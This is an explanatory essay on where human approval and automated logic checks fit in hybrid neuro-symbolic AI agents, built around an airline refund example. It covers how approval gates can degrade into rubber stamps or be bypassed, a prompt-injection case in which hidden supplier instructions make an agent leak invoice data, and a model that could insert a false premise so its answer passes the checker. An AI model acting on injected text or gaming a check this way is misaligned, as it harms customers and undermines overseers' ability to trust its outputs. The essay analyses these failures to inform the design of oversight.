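# Human Approval and Automated Logic Checks in Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic AI Systems

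## How a hybrid system reaches a decision, and where a person can step in

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In many recent systems the neural part is a language model, a neural network trained on text to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. A language model handles misspellings and half-finished sentences well, but it can be wrong without any sign of it. The symbolic part applies fixed procedures to rules or formulas, so it gives the same answer to the same input every time, and an expert can trace how it reached that answer. However, it cannot process a customer's e-mail until a person or another program has translated the e-mail into formulas.

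Researchers have combined neural and symbolic parts in different ways, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) places several of them on a scale of six types. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a symbolic search calls a neural network for guidance. In Logic Tensor Networks, designers write the rules into training, which penalizes the network whenever its output breaks one. In Logic-LM, an example from *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), a language model translates a problem into formulas and a separate program computes the answer. When a network learns rules through training, a reviewer has no formula to read in a particular case, and Belle and Marcus add that the network may not obey the rules once training ends. Who should approve what is a more practical question when the two parts visibly pass work to each other, as in Logic-LM,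 so the discussion from here on covers only systems of that kind.

An airline's refund assistant might use a language model to read a customer's message, formal rules to decide whether the customer qualifies, and a payment system to send the money. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) uses a similar airline chatbot to introduce the checker that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells. In that example, the airline may face legal trouble and lose the customer's trust if the chatbot wrongly says a refund is due. A refund passes through five steps, and an error in nearly any of them can lead to a wrong payment.

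### Writing the formal rules

The airline's refund policy is a document for people. Before the assistant can use it, someone has to restate it in logic. A language model can now do most of the drafting, with a person checking the draft or not, as the airline prefers. Suppose the result includes these two rules:

- **Rule 1.** If the airline cancelled the flight, the passenger qualifies for a refund.
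- **Rule 2.** If the passenger qualifies for a refund and has not accepted another flight, the airline pays back the fare.

A typical error at this step is a missing exception or a condition attached to the wrong thing. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that compiles written policies into rules for blocking an assistant's forbidden actions. On the airline policy from τ²-bench, a public test in which AI agents serve simulated customers, an automatic check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 raw candidate rules for structural defects. Some required the customer's confirmation just to look something up. Others depended on information that the action never receives, so they would have blocked it permanently. The check does not compare the rules with the policy text, so a well-formed rule that misstates the policy can still pass.

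Finding that sort of mistake requires comparing each rule with its source, which a person could do here. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, tried this on a system for insurance claims that closely resembles the refund assistant. They compared a travel policy with its machine-written rules, added missing clauses and predicates (the named properties that rules refer to), and tightened vague definitions. Accuracy on travel claims rose from 72.94% to 87.17%. Peer and Stabinger made the corrections themselves, so an ordinary claims department might see a smaller gain.

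Some policies are also hard to check with fixed rules. The flight-booking environment in *PROBE* (2026) has 20 policies, and fixed checks cover 16 of them, such as passenger limits and restricted destinations. For the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking, *PROBE* uses a language model as a judge during training.

### Translating the message into premises

A customer now writes, "Cancelled flight to Lisbon on 3 May, I'd like my money back please." The language model has to turn this into premises, the facts that the checker will take as given. It produces the premise that the airline cancelled the flight. The booking record supplies a second premise, that the passenger has not accepted a different flight.

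*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) divides the work the same way for written policies such as baggage allowances. The language model only extracts facts, and a symbolic program does the reasoning. The model's job is small but still matters a great deal. The customer's message never states who cancelled, so the model may have supplied the most likely reading, which may be false.

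A careful designer would avoid this particular danger by looking up the cancellation in the airline's own flight records. But many facts exist only in what the customer says or in documents the customer sends. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a documentation page for AWS's checker, describes a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker may pass the claim as valid. AWS also says that translation can contain errors, and it applies the words "mathematically sound" only to the step after translation.

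A reviewer at this point would see the message beside the list of premises. They could check one against the other without training in logic, provided the system shows the premises in plain words and shows which parts of the message it left out.

### Drawing the conclusion

The symbolic component, usually a solver, then checks whether the conclusion follows. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the rules and premises and looks for a way to make them all true. If there is none, the conclusion follows from the rules and premises.

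For the Lisbon refund, the solver starts from Rule 1 and Rule 2 and adds three statements:

1. The airline cancelled the flight. (premise)
2. The passenger has not accepted another flight. (premise)
3. The airline does not pay back the fare. (the opposite of the conclusion under test)

Statement 1 and Rule 1 give "the passenger qualifies for a refund". Adding statement 2 and Rule 2 gives "the airline pays back the fare", which contradicts statement 3. The three statements and two rules cannot all be true, so anyone who accepts the rules and statements 1 and 2 has to accept that the airline pays back the fare. Real solvers do this with many more rules, and with amounts and dates as well as yes-or-no facts.

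Without statement 2, the other statements can all be true, because the passenger may have accepted another flight, in which case Rule 2 does not apply and the airline need not pay. They can also all be true with statement 3 reversed. The refund is therefore possible but does not follow.

What the checker returns is its verdict. An and colleagues distinguish seven, of which five matter most for refunds.

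| Verdict | What it means | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises | "The airline pays", with both premises in place |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion | A draft reply refusing the refund, with the same premises |
| Undetermined (AWS's term is "satisfiable") | The conclusion is possible but does not follow | "The airline pays", with no information about another flight |
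| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | The airline cancelled, yet the passenger does not qualify |
| Ambiguous | Translations of the same message disagree | In one the airline cancelled, in another the customer did |

Some systems make fewer of these distinctions. Peer and Stabinger's design treats a claim as not covered unless the solver proves that the policy covers it. A missing fact therefore counts against the claimant, unless the operator has arranged for a person to review rejected claims.

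Suppose, finally, that the Lisbon flight left on time and the customer had cancelled her own booking a week earlier. The solver still goes through the derivation above without error, and the airline refunds a fare it does not owe. The proof guarantees a true conclusion only if the rules and premises are true, and the solver cannot tell from the formulas whether an aircraft took off on 3 May. A conclusion drawn from a false premise can still be true (she might have qualified for a refund on some other ground), but the proof does not guarantee it.

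A person who rechecks the solver's inference will normally find nothing wrong with it, so it is more useful to check what went into the proof. Solvers can return the premises and rules that a proof relied on, and Peer and Stabinger use this to call in a person when the proof involves a sensitive fact, such as a serious injury. An airline could do the same for any refund that depends on a medical excuse.

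### Acting on the conclusion

The language model typically makes the payment by calling a tool, a function in the airline's booking or payment system. Even after a valid verdict, the model may enter the wrong amount, pick the wrong booking or pay twice, and the system behind the tool may accept these errors. The airline policy in τ²-bench states twice that the booking system does not check whether cancellation rules are met.

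*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports the effect of putting a gate of 16 rules in front of the six tools that change records in that test. The gate blocked 33 calls across 24 runs, including 14 cancellations that the policy did not allow and 8 compensation payments of the wrong amount. The share of runs with at least one wrongful change fell by 19 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 30). That interval is wide, and the customers were simulated.

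This is also the last moment when a person can stop the refund. A clerk could see the amount, the recipient and the reason, then approve, change or refuse the payment. Human approval in this sense is a decision someone makes before a step takes effect.

### Monitoring and appeal

Once a refund has been paid or refused, the work passes to logging software and staff. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between watching a running system for changes in its behaviour and reconstructing a particular decision after something has gone wrong. The symbolic component makes reconstruction easier because it can record the rules and premises behind each decision. On appeal, staff could see at once that the Lisbon refund rested on the premise "the airline cancelled the flight".

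Errors at this step typically go unnoticed. If the airline changes its policy in June and no one updates the rules, the assistant will keep applying May's policy to every case. Appeals won't reveal every such error, because customers who were wrongly paid have no reason to complain. To find overpayments, staff have to read a sample of paid cases, and they may then need to revise the rules.

### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

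A person can therefore step in at each of the five steps, but "stepping in" can mean several different arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the usual phrase, "human in the loop", to aviation, where the human must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise an attack, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. Because its origins vary, the phrase is used loosely. Scaraggi and colleagues distinguish "in" from "on" the loop largely by how much control the human exercises.

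Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a sharper test based on whether the system produces its output if the person does nothing. If it doesn't, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If it does, but the person can still prevent or change the output, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch. In the refund office, a payment might wait until a clerk clicks "approve", or it might go out after ten minutes unless the clerk clicks "stop". The two screens could look almost identical, but when the clerk is away, the first system sends no payments and the second sends all of them. By this test, a compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if it becomes routine and the clerk stops paying attention.

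Review after the fact comes too late to stop the payment in question and can only improve later ones. Baum and Laux classify it as a delayed form of being on the loop. A review is after the fact only if the money has already moved. If the airline holds all of a day's refunds for an evening check, that check still comes before payment. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studies a clear example of delayed review, in which tutors read records of students' exchanges with an AI system and comment on its answers. The paper predicts that such work will spread because people can do it at their own pace while the system keeps running.

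People who vet the rules constrain every future refund but don't see any of them as it happens. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement "on the loop" too, but only if the same people can later review how the system has behaved and revise the rules. Someone who sets the rules and can't revise them later is designing the system rather than overseeing it.

An airline can use more than one arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the level of oversight to the stakes, with human approval of each case that exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people, and lighter supervision for the rest.

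### Three positions and four questions

Designers still have to decide how much to rely on people and how much on the logic checker, and there are three main positions. The first is that a person should approve each consequential step, such as a payment, before it takes effect. The second is that the logic checker should decide cases alone, while people focus on vetting its rules. The third is that the system should settle whatever it can, and people should see only the cases it cannot settle, such as those with an undetermined or ambiguous verdict.

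Which of these is right depends on whether language models translate ordinary language faithfully into logic, whether the formal rules are correct, whether human reviewers catch the errors in what they are shown, and whether a person must be accountable for the decision even when a machine would decide just as well.

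## The case for a person approving each consequential step

Supporters of this position would require a clerk to approve every refund payment, even after the automated logic check finds it valid. Cognizant, an IT services company, applies a version of this to its internal agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools). In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, explains that people must decide whether to approve transactions an agent starts, using criteria such as law, regulation and ethics.

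Supporters of human approval disagree about how long it should be required. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends human oversight of large refunds, payments and order cancellations "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Cognizant also lets its agents do more on their own as its trust in them increases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, predicts that the need for supervision will last, because an agent flexible enough to serve people with different needs will always fail some of the time.

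### How an approval gate works

Developers rarely have to build an approval gate, because the software libraries for making agents include one. LangChain's *Human in the loop* documentation describes an example. The developer lists the tools that need review, and when the model proposes a call to one of them, the software halts before the tool runs and saves its progress so that work can resume hours later. An airline would list the payment tool but not the one that only reads bookings. It could also add a condition so that only refunds above €200 need review.

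The reviewer may see very little. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a pending approval includes details such as the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments (the values the model has filled in). For the Lisbon refund, a clerk might see "pay_refund, booking 7K2M, €240". The clerk could check the amount against the booking, but could not tell from that line who cancelled the flight.

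An airline can show the person approving a step more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a screen for this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It quotes the user's original instructions, shows the exact call, and states in one sentence what the call would lead to given the earlier steps. Each statement links to the records that support it. In a test, 80 volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests with this screen and 55% with a short conventional prompt. Most of that improvement came from the added information, and it is uncertain how much arranging it well helps.

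LangChain gives the reviewer up to four powers:

- **Approve** the call as it stands.
- **Edit** the arguments before the tool runs.
- **Reject** the call and tell the model why.
- **Respond** in place of the tool, for example by answering a question the model has asked.

LangChain warns that a large edit to a tool call may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again, so a refund office could pay twice. OpenAI's version offers approval and rejection, and lets the application apply either answer to all later calls of the same tool in that run. If a clerk approves the first of a family's four refunds this way, the other three can go out without anyone reviewing them.

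If nobody answers, LangChain leaves the call pending and the tool does not run, so the airline keeps the money while the customer waits. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to "fail closed" when a review times out, which means the action does not go ahead. A refund office would still have to decide what happens to the claim. If it closed the claim after a week, the customer would be refused because a clerk was absent, even though nobody had decided to refuse the refund.

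Small software faults can also defeat a gate. LangChain checks the developer's condition again when the run resumes, and if the condition no longer holds, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose the fare was in dollars and the refund came to €201 when the gate stopped it. If the exchange rate moved overnight and the refund fell to €199, the tool would issue it even if the clerk had rejected it. LangChain therefore tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

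### What a person can add to the rules

A solver can use only the facts that its rules have variables for. A clerk reviewing refunds might notice that five customers with different names have sent the same hospital letter. If the rules record only whether a letter exists, all five claims can pass. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists the need for this kind of contextual judgment as a reason to pause an agent, along with the need for human authority or for clarification of what the user meant.

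The argument works only if the clerk can see the letters. A reviewer who sees only a tool name and an amount has less information about the claim than the solver has. Someone has to notice the first batch of duplicate letters. The airline could then add a variable so that the solver handles duplicates without a reviewer, but the next fraud may look quite different.

Some actions also can't be corrected afterwards. Once a refund has reached a fraudster's account, the airline may never get it back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after it has done something irreversible, the person is merely notified and has no control. Designers can reduce the problem by making more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution wherever the task allows them. An airline could hold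 payments for a day, though an e-mail promising a refund is still hard to take back.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue from the limits of testing that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it runs. Developers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence in advance. Even four calls, each to one of six tools, allow 1,296 sequences, before counting variations in amounts or bookings. Testing behaviour over many steps also takes far more resources than testing single answers, and reviewing finished outputs misses some errors.

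That conclusion goes a little further than the argument. Because testing is incomplete, something must check the actions at run time, but a program can do some of that work, as the 16-rule gate on the τ²-bench airline tools did. A person is necessary only where the check requires judgment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, since they would let machines verify properties that need no judgment, as a supplement to human review.

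The last argument is that a person can make exceptions for a customer. Suppose the airline cancels her flight and she accepts another, then learns that it will land after the funeral she is travelling to, so she stays at home. The solver correctly applies Rule 2, which gives her no refund because she accepted the other flight. A clerk with the authority to make exceptions could listen to her and refund her anyway. But clerks must be free to use that authority. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted by TechTarget, says that no reviewer will declare something wrong unless they can do so without a penalty.

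Requiring a person to approve payments does not help this customer, because the system never proposes to pay her. The airline would also need a person to approve refusals. Clerks with discretion may also give different answers to two customers with the same story. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist and vice president at AWS, expressed the general worry to Axios in 2025, saying that "not all humans are trustworthy" (*"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*).

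### Why oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want people to supervise AI agents, but they harshly criticize the way most products arrange it. Their position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiments. Their central claim is that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities the overseer needs.

Users struggle to review every step partly because there is so much to review. They must judge each step while trying to finish a task, and the agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. After approving one prompt after another, users stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Seeing a suggestion before they have formed a view tends to pull their judgment towards it.

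Other damage takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as the machine does more, and so are least prepared when it fails. A clerk who has spent two years only approving refunds may struggle to work one out from the policy, and a new clerk may never learn how.

Careless approval could even make the system worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by how users behave. If they count a tired clerk's approvals as successes, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which discourage careful reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility and do not document a case of it. They have broader evidence that skills fade, but much of it comes from users' own reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

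#### What developers could change

The paper recommends that developers add deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that make people think. A clerk might have to record a decision before seeing the system's, or choose whether to see it at all. At a high-stakes moment, the screen might display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Some products already add a simpler kind of friction. In an example from Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the reviewer has to type "confirm" in full to approve a refund, which makes an accidental approval less likely but doesn't require any thought about the refund.

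Developers should also limit the demands on the reviewer's attention. They can specify what the agent may do without asking and present related actions together. The interface should help people keep track of what the agent is doing, or catch up after their attention has drifted. A list of the agent's steps alone does this poorly. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when shown a long display of steps and summaries.

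#### What employers could change

Organisations that use agents would have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep the skill. Staff would also learn to read fluent output sceptically and to notice when they are tired. Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks would limit strain. Reviewers should know the subject and gain nothing from an approval, and employers should drop targets that reward volume alone.

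An employer could check whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how long they take and how often they disagree with the agent. It could also plant known errors, or "canaries", and send a reviewer who misses one for a break or retraining. The paper concedes that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Reviewers may also learn to look careful just to improve their figures.

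#### How well tested the remedies are

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi label two of the monitoring methods as new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. Most of the other remedies draw on earlier work, some of it experimental, but often in different settings. They cite a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems to support rotation, a study of AI search to support prompts that provoke thought, and a study of alerts in a clinical system to support tracking changes in acceptance rates. This evidence does not yet show how much the whole programme would help a clerk approving refunds, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call for evaluations to find out.

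The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. It also argues that better explanations would not solve the problem, because tired people seldom read explanations closely and a wrong one can mislead them further. Both replies are plausible, but the first leaves open whether clerks with one narrow task would adapt better than people supervising a general-purpose agent.

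### Which refund steps would get a gate

Under this view, the airline would have a person approve each new or changed rule, because a faulty rule affects every later case. Rules seldom change, so these approvals would add little work.

Having the clerk approve every translated message separately would roughly double their work. It makes more sense to show the premises on the payment screen, next to the customer's words, and to pause earlier only when the message is unclear. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* similarly reserves confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual.

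A clerk does not need to approve the solver's inference, since she would gain little from rechecking it. Supporters of human approval would still have her approve the payment, because a valid proof can rest on a false premise and the payment can still be booked incorrectly. The solver lets her take the reasoning as correct and spend her time on the premises, the recipient and the amount.

Those who see approval gates as temporary might later let small refunds through without approval. They would first want a good record for the whole system, including its translations and payments, since the solver's reliability is little evidence of theirs. They would also require approval for refusals, to protect customers like the one with the funeral. At the monitoring step, staff would audit past decisions instead of approving each one in advance.

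### The cost of gates, and what counts as consequential

Human approval takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller screen. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 refunds a day would take just over nine hours of clerks' time, not counting any calls to customers.

Approval gates can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. When people catch an error early, they have less work to redo. A refund has few steps, though, so an airline should expect to save less time or none.

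Requiring too many approvals may also make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then grows careless. When the reviewer had to see all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so these figures only illustrate the danger.

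Supporters can reply that only consequential steps need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering. The share would be much higher in a refund office, where the main job is paying people.

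Another way to reduce interruptions is to approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes such a feature in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and explains that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. But a person who approves the plan "refund the Lisbon fare" cannot catch a payment of €420 that should have been €240. Anthropic has since gone further by letting a classifier decide on actions by default in new Claude Code sessions, starting on 14 August 2026, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

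Deciding which steps are consequential is also hard. OpenAI suggests rating each tool by whether it can change records, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Such ratings can miss what several steps do together. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the tool is permitted, so the last step looks harmless. In the refund office, four payments of €60 on one booking would each pass under a €200 threshold, even though they total €240.

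Reviewers may disagree about the risks. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three reviewer roles, and it called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Agreement among human reviewers might be higher or lower.

Whatever the airline decides, it has to write the decision as a condition, which can miss cases just as the refund rules can. OpenAI's documentation includes a gate that holds an e-mail for review if its subject line contains the word "refund". If an assistant promised a refund in an e-mail with the subject "Your Lisbon flight", the e-mail would go out without review.

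## The case for letting a logic checker decide

An airline that writes a condition for every approval gate has already turned part of its clerks' judgment into rules. Supporters of the second position would go further and let a logic checker alone decide each refund. People would review the rules before the airline starts using them and whenever they change.

Companies have a practical reason to let a logic checker decide. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman complains that many companies still approve their agents' actions one by one, which limits the technology's benefit. But AWS sells the alternative, and the slowness of human approval would not by itself justify removing it. A better argument concerns what happens when the language model makes a mistake.

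### Checking a proposal

A model that only makes proposals, such as travel plans or mathematical proofs, can be wrong quite often without doing harm if a separate, sound program checks them. The program tests each proposal against a fixed specification, a formal statement of what any acceptable proposal must satisfy, and it is sound if it accepts only proposals that meet that specification. When it rejects a proposal, the model tries again, so a mistake causes delay but does not get through. A person who approved each proposal would only repeat a test that the program does more reliably.

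Software verification provides a clean example. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, describe VerIbMC, a system for proving facts about programs written in C. Loops are the hard part, because a loop may repeat any number of times and a verifier cannot work through every repetition. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that meets three conditions:

1. It is true before the loop starts.
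2. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards.
3. Together with the fact that the loop has ended, it implies whatever the programmer wants to prove.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program. Testing one that a model has suggested is usually much easier.

In one of the paper's examples, x starts at 1 and y can have any value. While x is at most 10, the program repeatedly sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The programmer wants a proof that y is below 10 at the end. A model might suggest the invariant "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The checker rejects this because y need not be 0 at the start. VerIbMC then tests the two halves separately and keeps "x = 1 or x + y = 11", which stays true on every pass through the loop. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y is at most 0 and the proof succeeds despite the model's mistake about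 y.

VerIbMC calls a language model only as a last step. First, an existing checker, ESBMC, tries to verify the program alone. If that fails, VerIbMC lists simple comparisons between the program's variables and constants, such as "x is at least 1", and keeps those that ESBMC can prove. The language model then suggests invariants, and ESBMC tests all of them. If no proof turns up within ten minutes, the program stays unproved.

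Pirzada and colleagues tried this on 499 usable test programs. ESBMC alone settled 114, some version of the system solved another 323 after the first stage, and no combination of model and method solved the remaining 62. The simple comparisons were enough for 75 of the 323, and the other 248 needed a suggestion from a model. The best model solved 314 of the 323 (97%), and the weakest solved 229 (71%). These rates are flattering because they exclude the 62 unsolved programs. Including those lowers the rates to 82% and 59%.

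The results for all 499 programs show how much the choice of model matters. The last column gives the results when the system skips the simple comparisons and accepts or rejects each suggestion as a whole.

| Language model | Solved by the full system | Solved without the symbolic help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 431 | 428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 424 | 409 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 382 | 380 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 352 | 328 |
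| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 307 |

The full system's figures are the best of three runs and the others come from a single run, so gaps of two or three programs mean little, but the gain for the two smallest models is clearer.

Replacing the weakest model with the strongest yields 89 more proofs, but the proofs are no more trustworthy, because ESBMC checked them all in the same way. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, since the test programs are public. That would inflate the number of programs solved, but it could not make a false invariant pass the check.

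The guarantee covers only what ESBMC checked. To keep the comparison with other tools fair, Pirzada and colleagues did not check for overflow bugs, which occur when a number grows too large for the memory that holds it. A program could therefore pass the check and still fail on a real computer. Most of the test programs were also short, with one loop and a few whole-number variables, so the solve rates are weak evidence of performance on large industrial programs.

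### When the model writes the premises

In VerIbMC, the programmer supplies both the program and the fact to prove, and the model can change neither. In the refund assistant, however, the model itself writes the premise "the airline cancelled the flight". If that premise is false, the proof can still be valid, as in the Lisbon case. The airline then pays a refund because of the model's mistake, whereas a mistake in VerIbMC wastes only a few seconds.

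A single task can involve both a proposal and a premise. At AWS's annual conference in December 2026, Garman described an agent that rebooks a family of four, including an infant, after an airline cancels their flight. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that the agent must keep all four on the same plane and the infant near a parent. The seats are a proposal, and a program can compare the four flight numbers and reject any plan that splits the family up. The passengers' ages are a premise. Suppose the agent took them from a hurried chat message and recorded the infant as an adult. The program might then accept a plan that puts the infant several rows from a parent, because its rule about children wouldn't apply.

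Letting a model retry can be dangerous if it revises the premises, though it is harmless if the model only revises a proposal. When a conclusion is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them, the system that An and colleagues built for AWS returns scenarios that suggest what else would have to be true. For a refund, one scenario might be that the airline cancelled the flight. A model told to fix its answer could add "since the airline cancelled your flight", and the answer would pass the next check even if the airline had not cancelled the flight. The application should instead ask the customer or, better still, look up the flight.

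The strongest version of this position therefore limits what the model may assert. The airline's records would supply as many premises as possible, while the model would identify the booking and suggest an outcome. A bad suggestion would then fail the check. For facts that exist only in a customer's words, AWS relies on several models to translate the same text.

### How AWS checks an answer

AWS sells this as Automated Reasoning checks, which compare what a chatbot says with a company's written policy. After the company uploads the policy, the software splits it into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. If a formula is malformed, the software returns it to the model with the error message.

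To combine the passages, the software then has to work out when two variables stand for the same thing. It merges variables with similar descriptions, and renames variables that share a name but have different descriptions. If it mistakenly merged "cancelled by the airline" with "cancelled by the passenger", passengers who had changed their minds would qualify for refunds. To help reviewers find errors, the service scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to the sentences it came from, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*.

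Next comes vetting. An and colleagues treat this stage as optional, although the case for removing the clerk depends on it. Reviewers have three main aids:

- An automatic check lists unused variables and rules that contradict each other.
- An English version of the rules lets people without training in logic read them. Fixed templates produce the English, so a language model cannot garble it.
- Tests compare the rules with what the reviewer expects. A reviewer can write sample questions and answers, or the solver can generate situations directly from the rules.

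The solver's situations are useful because they involve no translation. If the solver finds that a passenger who accepted another flight can still claim the fare, and the reviewer knows that she shouldn't, the fault must lie in the rules. A wrong answer to a sample question could come from the rules or from the translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that improve a policy with less manual effort. This saves labour, but people may then look at fewer of the rules.

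The remaining stages happen each time the chatbot answers. Several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so that "at least $50" and "not less than $50" count as the same. Each pair of premises and conclusion receives a confidence score:

confidence = (number of translations that support "if P, then C") ÷ (number of translations)

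A translation supports the statement "if P, then C" if the statement follows from it and the translation does not contradict P. Without the second condition, a translation that ruled out P would support any conclusion, because "if P, then C" is true whenever P is false. With three models, the score is 1 if they all agree and 2/3 if one disagrees. The default requires all three to agree, but they can still make the same translation error.

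Finally, the solver tests each pair against the rules, M. In the table, "M ⊨ X" means X follows from M, and "¬" means "not". The software checks the verdicts in the order shown and stops at the first that applies.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a length limit |
| Ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
| No translation | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
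| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P |
| Invalid | M and P together ⊨ ¬C |
| Valid | M and P together ⊨ C |
| Satisfiable (undetermined) | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M and P |

Testing for "impossible" first prevents premises that contradict the rules from producing an approval. When premises contradict the rules, every conclusion follows from the two together, including both "the airline pays" and "the airline does not pay", so the conditions for "valid" and "invalid" would both hold.

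According to an earlier version of An and colleagues' paper, the software also returns enough detail with the last four verdicts for an outsider to confirm them with a different theorem prover. An auditor could then check the logic without relying on AWS, but would still have to judge whether the translation was right.

The service runs in what AWS calls "detect mode", which means that it returns findings but does not block anything. The company's own application determines whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer a question. A checker therefore decides a case only if the airline's programmers write code that follows its verdict. The service also checks text exactly as it arrives, so AWS recommends separate filters against hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model.

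### The park ticket

An and colleagues illustrate the checks with a park's admission policy, where an answer that looks obviously right does not follow from the policy. Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who receives a discount pays a $10 processing fee. The park also sells credits in packs of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and pays for $1 of admission, up to half of the total. A visitor who uses credits can get no more than 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

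A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($9 on credits and $23.125 in cash) |
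| What she spends with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. Using credits shrinks her discount and raises the admission price by $5.625, but 15 credits save her $6, which brings the total just under her budget. No other number of credits works, because ten save too little and twenty would cover more than half the price.

The premises are that she is a senior, that it is the low season and that she has $35.40, which leaves open whether she buys credits. The conclusion "she cannot enter" is therefore possible but does not follow, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The software returns one scenario in which she gets in and another in which she doesn't, and the chatbot could use them to tell her about the credits. Two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid. Newer models might well get it right, but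 the solver considers every permitted number of credits each time.

The result also depends on which amount is taxed. The policy applies the tax to the "final expense", which An and colleagues take to mean the money she spends. If the park instead taxed the admission price before subtracting credits, using 15 credits would bring her total to about $35.94. Her cheapest option would then be to pay $35.75 without credits, and "not enough" would be valid. The solver would handle either reading correctly, so someone at the park has to say which one is meant.

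### Rules that block actions

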